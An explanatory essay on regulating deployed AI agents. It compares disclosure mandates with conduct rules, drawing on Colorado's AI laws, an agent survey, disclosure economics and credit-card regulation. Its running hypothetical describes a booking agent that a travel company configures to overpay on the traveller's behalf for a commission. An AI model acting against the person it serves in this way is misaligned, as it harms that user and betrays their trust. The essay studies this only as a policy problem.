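# Transparency Mandates and Conduct Rules for Deployed AI Agents

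## What AI agents are and two ways to regulate them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks and takes actions, such as buying or booking, with little human involvement. Rules for agents take two basic forms. A transparency mandate is a legal duty to disclose information. It leaves the underlying behaviour lawful and relies on recipients to act on the information. A conduct rule is a legal duty to act, or not to act, in a certain way, regardless of what anyone discloses. A single statute can contain both, as the two Colorado laws described below do.

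### What an agent does, and for whom

A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent takes actions itself, mostly without waiting for a person to decide. The model picks an action, such as opening a web page or filling in a form, and the surrounding software executes it and feeds the result back to the model. The model then picks the next action, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or someone stops it. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, a chatbot often does damage when a user acts on its output, for example by running malicious code it wrote, while an agent can do the damage directly, for example by hacking a website.

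To be included in the Index, a product had to do most of a task independently, though it could still turn to the user for critical choices. It had to pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls (requests from the model to outside software) without step-by-step instructions. It also needed write access to a computer, so that it could change things, and had to handle new and loosely specified tasks. Staufer and colleagues used these criteria to select products for a survey but expressly decline to settle what an agent is, so a legislature that wants to regulate agents has to write its own definition.

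Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a particular hotel room. One site offers the room for $425, and another offers it on the same terms for $450. The agent pays $450 because the travel company that runs it has configured it to prefer the more expensive site, which pays the company a commission on each booking.

The traveller is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The travel company is the deployer, the business that puts the agent to work. The developer (the "provider" in EU law) is the company that built the agent or its underlying model. The more expensive site is the counterparty, the business the agent deals with. The cheaper site is an affected outsider, which lost a sale and may never learn that an agent was involved. A regulator, such as a state attorney general, oversees all of them.

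One company can fill several of these roles or share a role with others. OpenAI controls both the model and the product in ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot sells a kit that runs on OpenAI's models and lets business customers configure their own agents. Staufer and colleagues point out that in such arrangements the platform cannot foresee every use and the deployer cannot inspect the model. A law that orders "the company" to explain an agent's action, without specifying which one, may therefore apply to a company that does not have the explanation.

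### What each kind of rule would require of the $450 booking

A transparency mandate can ask for three different things.

- *Who acted.* Identity disclosure means telling others that an AI agent is acting and for whom. The dearer site would learn that software was buying a room for a traveller. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains a duty of this family, for AI systems that interact with people.
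- *What was done.* An action log is a time-stamped record of what an agent did, made by the system it runs on. Here it would show a search, two offers at $425 and $450, and a payment of $450.
- *On what basis.* The stated basis is the set of reasons given for an action or decision. An honest one would mention the commission, which is a conflict of interest: a gain to the developer or deployer that may pull the agent's choices away from the user's interest.

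The usefulness of a disclosure depends on who receives it. A traveller who reads about the commission before paying can refuse the booking. A raw log would be of little use to that traveller, but a regulator with ten thousand logs could see that the agent passes over cheaper rooms whenever a partner site has a room to sell. A counterparty might use identity disclosure to admit agents, block them or quote them a different price. Competitors and researchers need published information because nobody is obliged to notify them privately.

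Agents make it harder to give users a notice in time. Among the products that Staufer and colleagues examined, ChatGPT Agent stops for the user's approval at checkout, where a notice could appear. Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, carries on once the user has started it. With a product like Comet, the traveller might not see a notice about the commission until the receipt arrives.

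Under a transparency mandate, the travel company may keep booking at $450 as long as it makes every disclosure the law requires. A conduct rule might forbid the agent to pay more than the lowest price it found for the same room, or forbid the company to take any commissions from sellers. Either rule would make the $450 booking a breach, even if the traveller had read a full account of the deal. A milder conduct rule is an approval gate, a point at which the agent must stop until a human agrees. The $450 booking could then go ahead, but only with the traveller's consent. A duty of loyalty is broader than any of these, and legally requires putting the interests of the person served first.

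The rooms in the example are identical, which hides a difficulty with conduct rules. If the $450 room came with free cancellation and the $425 room did not, then under a conduct rule someone would have to decide before the booking whether they were "the same room". A disclosure rule can leave that decision to the traveller, but the traveller hired an agent partly to avoid reading the terms of hotel rooms.

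Liability after harm is separate from transparency mandates and conduct rules. The traveller would have to discover the overpayment, show that the company was legally responsible for it, and sue, which hardly anyone would do for $25. Mandates and conduct rules apply before any loss, and a regulator can generally punish a breach without first finding an injured customer. They also help people who sue, because the log that a mandate requires a company to keep is evidence a claimant would otherwise lack.

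### Colorado swaps one design for the other

Colorado has enacted two laws within two years, one weighted towards conduct rules and the other towards transparency, although as of early December 2026 neither has governed any decisions. The earlier law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), applied to "high-risk" AI systems and required their developers and deployers to use reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run risk management programmes and assess the impact of each system annually and within 90 days of any modification, according to the trade publication HR Dive. A deployer that discovered its system had discriminated had 90 days to tell the attorney general, according to a handout published by the New Mexico Legislature. A company that met all its obligations earned a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning a court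 would assume it had been careful unless someone proved otherwise.

The 2024 law also required disclosures, including notices to consumers and public statements about the systems in use, but its other provisions caused most of the trouble. Governor Jared Polis signed it "with reservations" and complained of a "complex compliance regime" in a letter quoted in Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*. Almost immediately, Polis, the bill's sponsor and the attorney general promised in writing to revise it, citing the technology industry's concerns (The Colorado Sun, 2026). Two attempts at a deal failed in 2025, and the legislature moved the start date from February to June 2026. Then Elon Musk's company xAI sued. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026. Fifteen days later the legislature passed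 a replacement by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and Polis signed it on May 14.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers automated technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision about a person in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services. The sequence of duties runs roughly as follows:

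1. The developer gives the deployer documentation: intended uses, known limitations, categories of training data, and instructions for monitoring and human review.
2. Before using the technology in a decision, the deployer notifies the consumer. A prominent public notice, such as a link near the transaction, is enough.
3. If the decision goes against the consumer, the deployer has 30 days to describe in plain language what it decided and what part the technology played. It must also provide a simple way to ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data used.
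4. The consumer may then seek correction of inaccurate personal data (though not of opinions, predictions or scores) and ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The new law firmly regulates conduct only in its requirements for human review. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not default to the system's output. How many people will get such a review depends on what "commercially reasonable" turns out to mean. California's rules, which start on the same day, cover fewer systems because they apply only where the technology substantially replaces human decision-making, but they go further for the systems they cover. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that businesses there must offer either an opt-out from automated decisions or an appeal to a human who can reverse them, with some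 exceptions.

Supporters defended the Colorado rewrite mostly as a compromise that businesses could accept. In The Colorado Sun's report, the head of the Colorado Technology Association, a trade group, described it as more workable for startups and small employers while still protecting consumers. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the bill, said that "everybody lost and everybody won". A coalition of labour and consumer groups welcomed it as a first step. Javier Mabrey, a Democratic representative, voted for it but attacked it because consumers, and sometimes the companies themselves, do not know how these systems reach their results. He also wanted individuals to be able to sue.

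The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objected to what was removed from the 2024 law. Its *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) correctly lists the duty of care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general as removed, and criticises the exemptions and the lack of private lawsuits. The exemptions are large. Insurers subject to the state's existing insurance rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business, and most of the act does not apply to organisations covered by the federal health privacy law except when they make employment decisions. The complaint about private lawsuits is weaker as a comparison with the 2024 law, which did not allow them either.

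Under the new act, a developer or deployer can still be liable for discrimination under Colorado's anti-discrimination statutes, with fault divided between them, and a contract cannot shift the cost of a company's own discrimination onto its business partner. But the legislature removed the duty to look for discrimination in advance. A rejected applicant now has to suspect a problem from the notice and the explanation, then bring a claim under older law. That may work for someone whose file contains an obvious error, but it seems much less likely to work when a system marks people down in a pattern visible only across thousands of applicants, which an impact assessment might have caught.

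Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The act budgets $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that the work will take 40% of one full-time employee's time.

Much also depends on rules that the attorney general must adopt by January 1. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) would require deployers to give the principal reasons for an adverse outcome, which the statute's wording does not plainly demand. Both sides were unhappy with a revised draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for a grace period of at least twelve months on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, arguing that the attorney general's promise to concentrate on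 "egregious and intentional violations" is not binding. EPIC testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers continue to avoid responsibility.

Colorado still imposes some conduct rules. In the same session, it required chatbot operators to disclose that users are talking to AI and to protect teenagers from sexually explicit content and simulated emotional dependence. Lawmakers also passed a ban on using surveillance data about individuals to set their prices or wages, but Polis vetoed it (Vivek, 2026, *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*). The $450 hotel booking appears to fall outside the new automated-decision law because the act does not cover travel and excludes "differentiated product recommendations" from its definition of a consequential decision.

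### What agent developers disclose unprompted

Where no law applies, the traveller depends on what companies choose to reveal. Staufer and colleagues collected 45 pieces of information on each of the 30 products they studied, drawing on public documents and correspondence with developers. The information is current as of December 31, 2025.

Of the 30 agents, 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default, to users or third parties, that they are AI. Companies that sell agent-building platforms to businesses generally leave disclosure to their customers. Only seven products publish stable technical identifiers that a website can check, while six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. ChatGPT Agent is the only product that signs its requests cryptographically, so that a website can verify where they came from.

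Records of actions are more common. Ten products show users a detailed trace of the agent's actions along with its visible reasoning, and six show summarised reasoning without the trace. Twelve either have no usage monitoring or only warn users who hit a usage limit. These features mostly serve the person using the agent, and a trace on the traveller's screen doesn't help the cheaper hotel site or a regulator.

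Safety had the least information, with 135 of 240 entries blank. Twenty-five products had no published internal safety results and 23 had no information on outside testing, though nine had published scores on capability benchmarks. Companies seem more willing to publish what their agents can do than what might go wrong, as one would expect if they disclose what serves their commercial interest.

A blank entry means only that the researchers found nothing public. The company may have run the tests and kept the results private, and Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents themselves. They gave every developer four weeks to correct the record, and only four developers sent substantive comments. They conclude that voluntary reporting looks insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed. The numbers support the view that disclosure will stay patchy if it is voluntary, but a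 survey of documents cannot show whether compulsory disclosure would change how agents behave. The Index also has no category for commercial ties between deployers and sellers, so it cannot be used to estimate how many of the 30 agents might have paid the $450.

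## How a disclosure can change what happens

The $450 hotel booking is still legal under a transparency mandate, so the mandate helps the traveller only if someone changes their behaviour after learning about the commission. This can happen in four ways.

- *Choice.* The traveller reads about the commission and books elsewhere.
- *Anticipation.* The travel company expects customers to object and drops the commission before they do.
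- *Intermediaries.* A journalist, a rating firm, a rival or a piece of software acts on the disclosure, or turns it into something the traveller can use.
- *Enforcement.* A regulator or a court uses the record as evidence that the company broke some other rule.

### The action cycle

Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, examined eight American disclosure systems, including restaurant hygiene grades and corporate financial reporting. They describe a loop of six steps, which they call the action cycle:

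1. A legislature or agency sets up a disclosure system.
2. The system compels companies to publish new information.
3. Users notice the information and weigh it.
4. Users change what they do.
5. The companies notice the change and work out what caused it.
6. The companies respond, ideally by improving the product.

The last two steps can fail even after customers have reacted. A manager who sees bookings fall may blame a rival's advertising. Fung and colleagues suggest that food manufacturers could misread falling sales of sugary cereals in the same way. Carmakers may understand why customers avoid a car prone to rolling over but still need three or four years to redesign it.

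Fung and colleagues also distinguish having effects from being effective. A nutrition label has an effect if shoppers use it to pick low-calorie biscuits. But Congress required the labels in order to reduce heart disease and cancer, and if those biscuits are high in saturated fat, the label has changed behaviour without serving its purpose. A company can read in a conduct rule what it has to change, but under a disclosure rule it has to infer this from its customers.

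In this account, users act on information when it is valuable to them, available when they are deciding, and easy to understand. Los Angeles County's restaurant grades meet all three conditions, since a diner sees an A, B or C in the window just before walking in. Early researchers credited the grades with better hygiene and fewer hospital admissions for food-related illness. Reports of hospital errors were much less effective. Patients often cannot plan a hospital stay, insurance and distance limit their options, and it can take an expert investigation to tell an error from an unlucky outcome.

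Fung and colleagues rate several disclosure systems "highly effective", including restaurant grades and corporate financial reporting. They chose the eight systems they studied partly because those systems were mature and had strong public backing, so the ratings provide little evidence of how often disclosure works in general.

### How many customers switch

Choice looks weak once one multiplies out the steps. A traveller has to notice the statement about the commission, understand it, have somewhere else to book, and then actually book there. The share who switch is the product of four probabilities, each measured among the people who got through the step before:

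P(switches) = P(notices) × P(understands) × P(has an alternative) × P(acts)

In an illustrative case, 600 of 1,000 travellers notice the statement, 240 of them understand it, 120 of those have a real alternative and 60 of those book elsewhere. At least 40% of the travellers who reach each step get through it, yet only 6% of all travellers change their booking. Bigger type would not help much, because the share would rise only to 10% even if every traveller noticed the statement.

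The assumed share of people who act may be too high. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) cites research on workplace retirement plans in which only about 15% of people who left an investment seminar planning to change their investments did so. Using 0.15 for this last factor lowers the share of travellers who switch to 1.8%.

Whether losing 6% of its customers would persuade the company to give up the commission depends on how much each customer is worth to it. Suppose the commission is $20 a booking. With the notice in place, the company still collects $18,800 on 940 bookings. Giving up the commission would keep the other 60 customers, but the company would come out ahead only if each of them brought in more than about $313 of other profit ($18,800 ÷ 60). A company with loyal, high-spending customers might do it, but one that sells people a single cheap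 weekend away would not.

### When silence counts as bad news

An older argument in economics implies that disclosure mandates should rarely be necessary. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom reasoned that good sellers will disclose voluntarily and buyers will then treat silence as a sign of poor quality.

Suppose booking agents come in five equally common grades of honesty, from 1 to 5, and every company can prove its agent's grade at no cost. If all the companies kept quiet, buyers would assume the average, which is 3. Companies with a 4 or a 5 gain by publishing their grades. The silent ones now average 2, so companies with a 3 publish too. That lowers the average to 1.5, and the companies with a 2 follow. Only those with a 1 have nothing to gain, so buyers can infer that a silent company has a 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

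The argument assumes that buyers think the worst of a company that keeps quiet. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple game where senders could reveal or withhold private information and receivers had to act on what they got. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. Senders kept quiet because they expected to get away with it. How much they withheld closely tracked their beliefs about what receivers would do, and those beliefs were accurate on average.

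Travellers get very little feedback that might make them warier. Someone who pays $450 and never sees the $425 offer has no chance to learn that a silent company was hiding something. Developers that publish capability scores but no safety results may be relying on similar trust. A mandate requires companies to disclose information, but it doesn't ensure that anyone reads it.

### Anticipation, and the danger of conformity

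Companies often respond to a disclosure requirement before their customers do. Fung and colleagues report that manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before their emissions figures first became public, and that food companies introduced healthier products well before nutrition labels became compulsory. A requirement can have this effect even if no customer reads the disclosure, as long as managers worry that some will.

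Managers may respond to that worry without reducing harm. Some manufacturers lowered their reported pollution only by changing how they estimated it. Journalists ranked the "worst polluters" by pounds of chemicals released, which gave factories a reason to reduce the weight of their releases, even though residents cared about toxicity and exposure.

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, identified a subtler problem, which arises when the person being observed is an expert who wants to appear competent. Earlier work by the economist Bengt Holmström had found that when the problem is getting someone to put in effort, extra information about that person never hurts the employer, but in Prat's model it can. The employer always sees the consequence of the expert's decision (whether it turned out right), and Prat asks whether the employer should also see the action (what the expert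 chose).

In Prat's example, one of two options, A or B, is right, each half the time. Half of all experts are good and half are bad, and they don't know which they are. A good expert's private information always points to A when A is right, but is no better than a coin toss when B is right. A bad expert's information is always a coin toss.

If the employer sees only whether the decision turned out right, experts do best by being right as often as they can, so they follow their information. Good experts are then right 3/4 of the time and bad ones 1/2, for an average of 5/8. Now let the employer see the choice as well, and suppose the employer expects experts to follow their information. The employer's estimate of the chance that an expert is good would be:

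| | A was right | B was right |
|---|---|---|
| Expert chose A | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Expert chose B | 0 | 1/2 |

Only a bad expert could choose B when A was right. Choosing A never looks worse and sometimes looks better, so an expert whose information points to B will choose A anyway. Experts stop acting on their information and all make the same choice, which is right half the time instead of 5/8 of the time. The employer also can no longer tell good experts from bad ones.

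Prat does not recommend hiding actions in general. If good experts could recognise B at least three-quarters of the time, the problem in this example would disappear, and seeing the action would help the employer judge ability. Showing actions also becomes safer as consequences become easier to see, because an expert who conforms and turns out to be wrong suffers for it. Prat's field evidence is thin. In a 1992 comparison, US pension funds, whose investors discuss strategy directly with the managers, did worse than mutual funds, whose investors typically look at yearly returns. Many other differences between the two could explain that.

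The companies that configure AI agents have reputations to protect, much as Prat's experts have careers. A deployer that had to publish every step of every booking might set its agent to pick famous hotel chains even when the agent has found something better, because nobody criticises that choice. It would have less reason to do so if it also had to publish how the bookings turned out, for instance the price paid next to the lowest price found for the same room.

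### Intermediaries and enforcers

Most people who benefit from a company's published accounts never read them. Securities analysts, brokers and financial advisers read them and pass on a simpler version. Environmental groups have similarly used raw pollution data to rank factories and made the results searchable by zip code. But these intermediaries have their own aims. Fung and colleagues note that a local environmental group may exaggerate a toxic threat to attract members.

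Intermediaries and enforcers have used the same data on American mortgage lending. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, which Congress strengthened in 1989, requires banks to disclose their lending by race, gender, income and census tract. Advocacy groups used the figures to build public cases against particular banks and then negotiated with them. Under a separate law, the Community Reinvestment Act, regulators consider the figures when a bank applies for a merger or acquisition. Researchers have observed that banks tended to improve their lending before they applied.

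Fung and colleagues also rate this system highly effective, but its effect owes little to customers comparing banks. Officials could refuse a bank's request to merge, and the figures would probably have achieved much less without that power. The case is therefore better evidence for combining disclosure with conduct rules than for disclosure alone.

### The case against mandated disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider, law professors at Chicago and Michigan, are the best-known critics of mandated disclosure. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of the pair's book, writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". They object to laws that require a standard package of information for people facing an unfamiliar and complicated decision, such as whether to take out a mortgage or have an operation. They found several hundred statutes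 mandating disclosures in California, Michigan and Illinois alone.

They argue that failure is inherent in the method because it requires too many unlikely steps. Lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must assemble and deliver it properly, and recipients must read, understand and use it. Each notice also takes attention away from the others. By the book's count, a typical American mortgage closing includes 49 separate disclosure documents.

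Mandated disclosure can be harmful as well as wasteful. Large and small companies pay roughly the same to draw up a form, so small ones pay more per customer. Educated customers gain most from the information, while everyone bears the cost. A court might strike out an oppressive contract term because it was hidden, but may let it stand if the customer has signed a notice about it. Lawmakers may regard a problem as solved once they have passed a disclosure mandate. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015), in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, want policymakers to ask which problems need regulation at all, and then what would help. They offer no single replacement for disclosure, but accept that very simple information, such as a restaurant grade, can be useful.

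Bubb (2015), in *TMI?*, points out that a disclosure can work without teaching people anything. When Starbucks posted calorie counts, average calories per transaction fell by 6%, even though a survey found no significant improvement in what customers knew about calories. But more customers mentioned calories, health or nutrition as reasons for their choice. Bubb also cites a study that estimated that Canada's graphic cigarette warnings reduced smoking prevalence by between 12.1% and 19.6%.

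This kind of disclosure pushes people toward a particular choice, and Bubb worries that a government must know what people ought to choose before it does this. It may be reasonable to assume the government knows this about smoking, or about investment funds with needless fees. The assumption is harder to make about hotel rooms, because some travellers would pay another $25 for free cancellation. Bubb would have regulators test each mandate on its merits instead of presuming against all of them, which seems right given how much the results vary.

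The two sides also read the history of disclosure laws differently. Congress passed the Truth in Lending Act in 1968, simplified it in 1980, and heard the same complaints again after the 2008 financial crisis. Ben-Shahar and Schneider treat the repeated repairs as proof of failure. Graham, in *Disclosure Dilemmas*, sees repair as normal. American securities law began in 1933 without standardised reports or coverage of railroads and banks, and it improved over decades as accountants, auditors and rating agencies gained a stake in maintaining it. The two laws may have fared differently partly because of who read the disclosures. Investors have professionals who notice bad disclosure and complain about it, whereas most people take out a mortgage only a few times in their lives.

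### Three gaps in AI disclosure laws

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this scepticism to laws that require AI developers to describe their training data, such as California's AB 2013. It identifies three "disclosure fallacies", each a gap between a law's purpose and what it achieves.

- *The specification gap.* The required information does not fit the purpose. People who want to know whether a developer trained a model on their personal data need some way to query the dataset, and no current policy mandates one. AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary.
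- *The enforcement gap.* Nobody makes sure that the disclosures appear and are true. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of the products it sampled misrepresented their vitamin A and C content. It later abandoned random sampling, and it secured only two court injunctions for misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. AB 2013 gives no specific agency the job of enforcement, and since an honest disclosure can invite a copyright lawsuit, a developer may find it cheaper to break the disclosure law.
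- *The impact gap.* The information is public, but developers do not change their practices and the public understands no more than before.

The specification and enforcement gaps disrupt the second step of the action cycle, and the impact gap covers every later step. A law can therefore fail before consumers have a chance to respond.

Claims about booking agents should be easier to check than claims about training data. Shen and colleagues explain that outsiders can rarely verify a description of a dataset by questioning the finished model. With a booking agent, a regulator could make a hundred test bookings and compare the prices, and the more expensive hotel site has its own record of the commissions it paid. The specification gap would be just as serious, though. A company could truthfully state that it "may receive commissions from partners" without revealing whether a commission determined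 which room the agent booked.

### Could software do the reading?

An AI agent does not tire at the forty-ninth document. Suppose the traveller had one that worked only for the traveller and read every site's disclosures before booking. The chance of noticing might rise to 1, and the chances of understanding and of acting to 0.9 each. If the chance of having an alternative stayed at 0.5, about 40% of travellers would switch instead of 6%. These numbers are as hypothetical as the earlier ones, but they illustrate how an agent could help travellers notice, understand and act on disclosures. It could also search more thoroughly for a room, though it couldn't find another hotel in a town that has only one.

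Software might also bring unravelling closer to what Grossman and Milgrom described. A programmer can make the software treat every missing disclosure as the worst case, which many of the receivers in the experiment by Jin and colleagues did not do. If enough customers used such software, companies that stayed silent would lose business, and honest companies would have a reason to publish without a mandate.

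Even if only one traveller in ten had such an agent and the rest behaved as before, about 9.5% of travellers would switch. The company would then gain by dropping its $20 commission if each lost customer was worth more than about $190, down from $313. Travellers without an agent would benefit too, unless the company could tell which customers had one and took commissions only on the others. Rules that make agents identify themselves could make that easier.

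The data also has to suit the reader. Fung and colleagues observed that human travel agents are more likely to use airline safety figures when popular websites display them prominently. The equivalent for software is a standard machine-readable format, and companies that dislike comparison have good reason to lobby against one. *Full Disclosure*, a 2007 book on transparency policy, anticipated something like this. According to its chapter *Toward Collaborative Transparency*, information technology can contribute to every step of the action cycle but will not free disclosure policies from their political and economic constraints. Some disclosures, such as graphic warnings that work on smokers' emotions, would also lose their force if software condensed them into a line of text.

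The hardest problem is that the company earning the commission also runs the traveller's agent in the $450 example. That agent could read the notice correctly and still book the more expensive room, because the company configured it to. Fung and colleagues saw the same difficulty with human representatives, whose goals may differ from those of the people they act for. For software to fix the choice route, the traveller would need a second agent from someone with no stake in the booking, and would have to find out who pays for it.

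## Consumer law: telling buyers compared with limiting sellers

Credit cards allow an unusually good comparison of a transparency mandate with conduct rules, because one American law imposed both on the same banks within a few months. Congress passed that law, the Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act, in May 2009. Chris Dodd, its lead sponsor in the Senate, agreed with a colleague who accused card companies of "trip-wire pricing", meaning that they profited from customers' mistakes.

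The Act's main conduct rules limited what banks could charge:

- From February 2010, a bank could not charge a fee for going over the credit limit unless the customer had agreed in advance to such fees.
- From August 2010, a late fee generally could not exceed $25, or $35 if one of the customer's previous six payments had also been late.
- Banks lost most of their freedom to raise a customer's interest rate at their own discretion.

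From February 2010, the transparency mandate required each monthly statement to show how long it would take to clear the balance through minimum payments alone, and the total cost. Next to this, the bank had to print the monthly payment that would clear the balance in 36 months, with its total cost. The mandate did not stop customers from paying only the minimum or banks from collecting the interest.

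### What the fee limits and the notice achieved

Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015), in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, followed 160 million card accounts at eight of the largest US banks, month by month. The Act arrived just after a financial crisis, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have mixed up the effects of the law and the recession. But the Act did not cover small-business cards, which gave the researchers a comparison group for a difference-in-differences study:

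effect of the Act = change on consumer cards − change on small-business cards

If fees fell by 6 points on consumer cards and by 1 point on business cards, the Act's estimated effect would be a 5-point reduction. The method assumes that fees on the two kinds of card would have moved in parallel without the law, which is plausible because they had done so before 2010. At most banks, the same division issues both kinds, checks the applicant's personal credit score for both, and can pursue the owner's personal assets if a small business does not pay.

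The fee limits worked. Among customers with credit scores below 660, roughly the bottom 30% of accounts, yearly fees fell by 5.3% of the amount borrowed, or $57.69 per account. Customers with higher scores had paid much less in fees before the limits, and saved 0.5%, or $7.59. The lower-score group did 23% of the borrowing, so the overall saving was about 1.6% of balances. Applied to the $744 billion that Americans owed on credit cards in early 2010, this comes to $11.9 billion a year.

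Most of the saving for customers with low scores, 3.3 of the 5.3 points, came from over-limit fees, which fell almost to zero in the month when banks first needed consent to charge them. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks mostly kept approving purchases that took a customer over the limit and stopped charging for them, although a few banks seem to have declined the purchases instead. The rule worked more like an approval gate than a ban on the fee, and customers who did nothing were treated as having refused.

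The repayment notice had a much smaller effect. The share of accounts paying about the 36-month amount rose by 0.4 percentage points, from a base of 5.3%. Agarwal and colleagues detected no change in total payments, but they could have missed a small one because repayments vary so much with the seasons and the economy. They therefore calculated the most the notice could have saved by assuming that everyone who moved to the 36-month amount had previously paid nothing. Each of those customers would save about $24 a year in interest, for a total of $57 million across the country. The estimated saving from the fee limits is about 200 times as large.

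That ratio makes disclosure look worse than it should. The notice and the limits dealt with different problems, and nobody tested a well-designed warning about late fees against a cap on late fees. The notice also had less room to help, because about 59% of accounts with a balance were already paying it off faster than the 36-month schedule before the Act. Many online customers probably never saw the notice, because banks often put it only in the full statement, a PDF that customers had to open. Even so, $57 million is a generous upper limit on its savings, and a notice several times as effective would still have saved far less than the fee rules did.

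### Whether lenders recovered the money elsewhere

Banks and some economists had predicted that limits on fees would push up other prices. In economic theory, this would happen under either of two conditions. If competition has already eliminated profits, a bank that loses fee income has to raise another price or leave the market. If customers notice every fee, they already choose cards by the total price, so a bank can lower one fee and raise another without losing customers. A fee limit therefore saves customers money only when sellers are making profits and buyers overlook the fee.

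Agarwal and colleagues looked for a rise in interest charges on the low-score accounts, where banks had lost the most, and their best estimate was about zero. They could not exclude a partial recovery, but they ruled out with 95% confidence that banks had recovered more than 61% of the lost fees through interest. Other fees and banks' income from merchants did not rise, and credit limits did not fall detectably. *Credit Card Pricing*, a separate study by Bar-Gill and Bubb, found the same pattern using banks' published terms and card agreements. In a PYMNTS interview also titled *Credit Card Pricing*, Bar-Gill said that the fees the Act targeted had fallen and other prices had not changed meaningfully, but cautioned that limited data might have hidden an increase.

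This evidence has two gaps. If banks had raised interest rates on consumer and small-business cards together, comparing the two card types would not have revealed the increase. Agarwal and colleagues also had less than two years of data from after the main rules began, too little to show whether banks later invented new fees or invested less. Banks sometimes recover part of the revenue they lose to a price cap. Agarwal and colleagues cite research on a later cap on debit-card charges to merchants, which found that banks made up about 30% of the lost revenue.

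Averages can also hide people who lost out. In *Private Information and Price Regulation in the US Credit Card Market*, Nelson (2025) studied the Act's limits on raising interest rates, using data covering roughly 90% of US credit card balances. About half of the accounts that carried debt had at least one discretionary rate increase a year before the Act, and almost none did afterwards.

Lenders had used these increases to adjust prices as they learned about each customer. They could offer a low opening rate and raise it later if the customer turned out to be risky or seemed unlikely to leave. Once they lost that option, they had to set a rate for a pool of new customers without knowing how each would behave. Among customers with similar credit scores, the gap between the lowest and highest quarters of rates narrowed from about 7.5 percentage points to 5.

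Nelson used a model of the market to estimate who gained. Average prices fell, and borrowers as a group were better off at every level of credit score. People whose finances worsened gained a kind of insurance, because they could keep the rate they had received in better times. But the safest subprime borrowers (those with low scores who were likely to repay) had to share the cost of riskier ones, and over 30% of them faced prices higher than they were willing to pay. This is compatible with the finding by Agarwal and colleagues that total lending held up, because some people could have stopped borrowing while others borrowed more.

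Nelson's result depends heavily on how profitable the market was. Markups exceeded 40% for the typical subprime customer before the Act, so lenders could absorb much of the cost. With low markups, the gains to borrowers would have shrunk or turned into losses. These estimates come from a simulation that holds other conditions as they were before the Act, so they are less direct than the measured fall in fees. The Act may also have slightly weakened competition. According to *Does the Card Act Affect Price Responsiveness?*, which also used small-business cards for comparison, lenders became less likely to match their rivals' rate cuts, particularly in areas with many subprime borrowers.

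The same reasoning applies to a ban on the $20 commission in the hotel example. If companies earn large profits from their booking agents and travellers do not notice the commissions, a ban should save travellers money. If the companies compete fiercely and use commissions to fund a free service, they may start charging a subscription. Travellers who rarely book would then be worse off, even if the agent chose better rooms for them. A regulator would want to know the companies' profit margins before choosing the rule.

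### Licence terms that almost nobody opens

The repayment notice appeared on a document that customers had some reason to open, whereas software licences can sit behind a link. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

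The researchers were testing a common argument against regulating contract terms, that in a competitive market a few careful buyers are enough to make sellers treat all buyers fairly. One or two buyers in 1,000 are very few to have that effect. Suppose two of every 1,000 travellers read about the commission and book elsewhere. The travel company still collects $19,960 in commission from the other 998, so it would gain by dropping the commission only if each lost customer was worth almost $10,000 in other profit.

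Making the terms easier to reach would help little. Shoppers could already compare software online easily, and Bakos and colleagues conclude that the obstacle was the effort of reading and understanding the terms. A link near the checkout, the kind of notice Colorado's new law accepts, makes a document easier to find but no easier to read. The study can't show whether these shoppers would also have ignored a single plain sentence on the payment page.

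### Restaurant grades and the disputed fall in illness

For years, Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades were the standard example of disclosure that worked. The county introduced the grades in 1998 as letters in restaurant windows, which were easy to read. In 2003, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that after the grades were introduced, inspection scores rose, customers responded to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. Nearly 30 places worldwide have since adopted grades, often citing the fall in illness.

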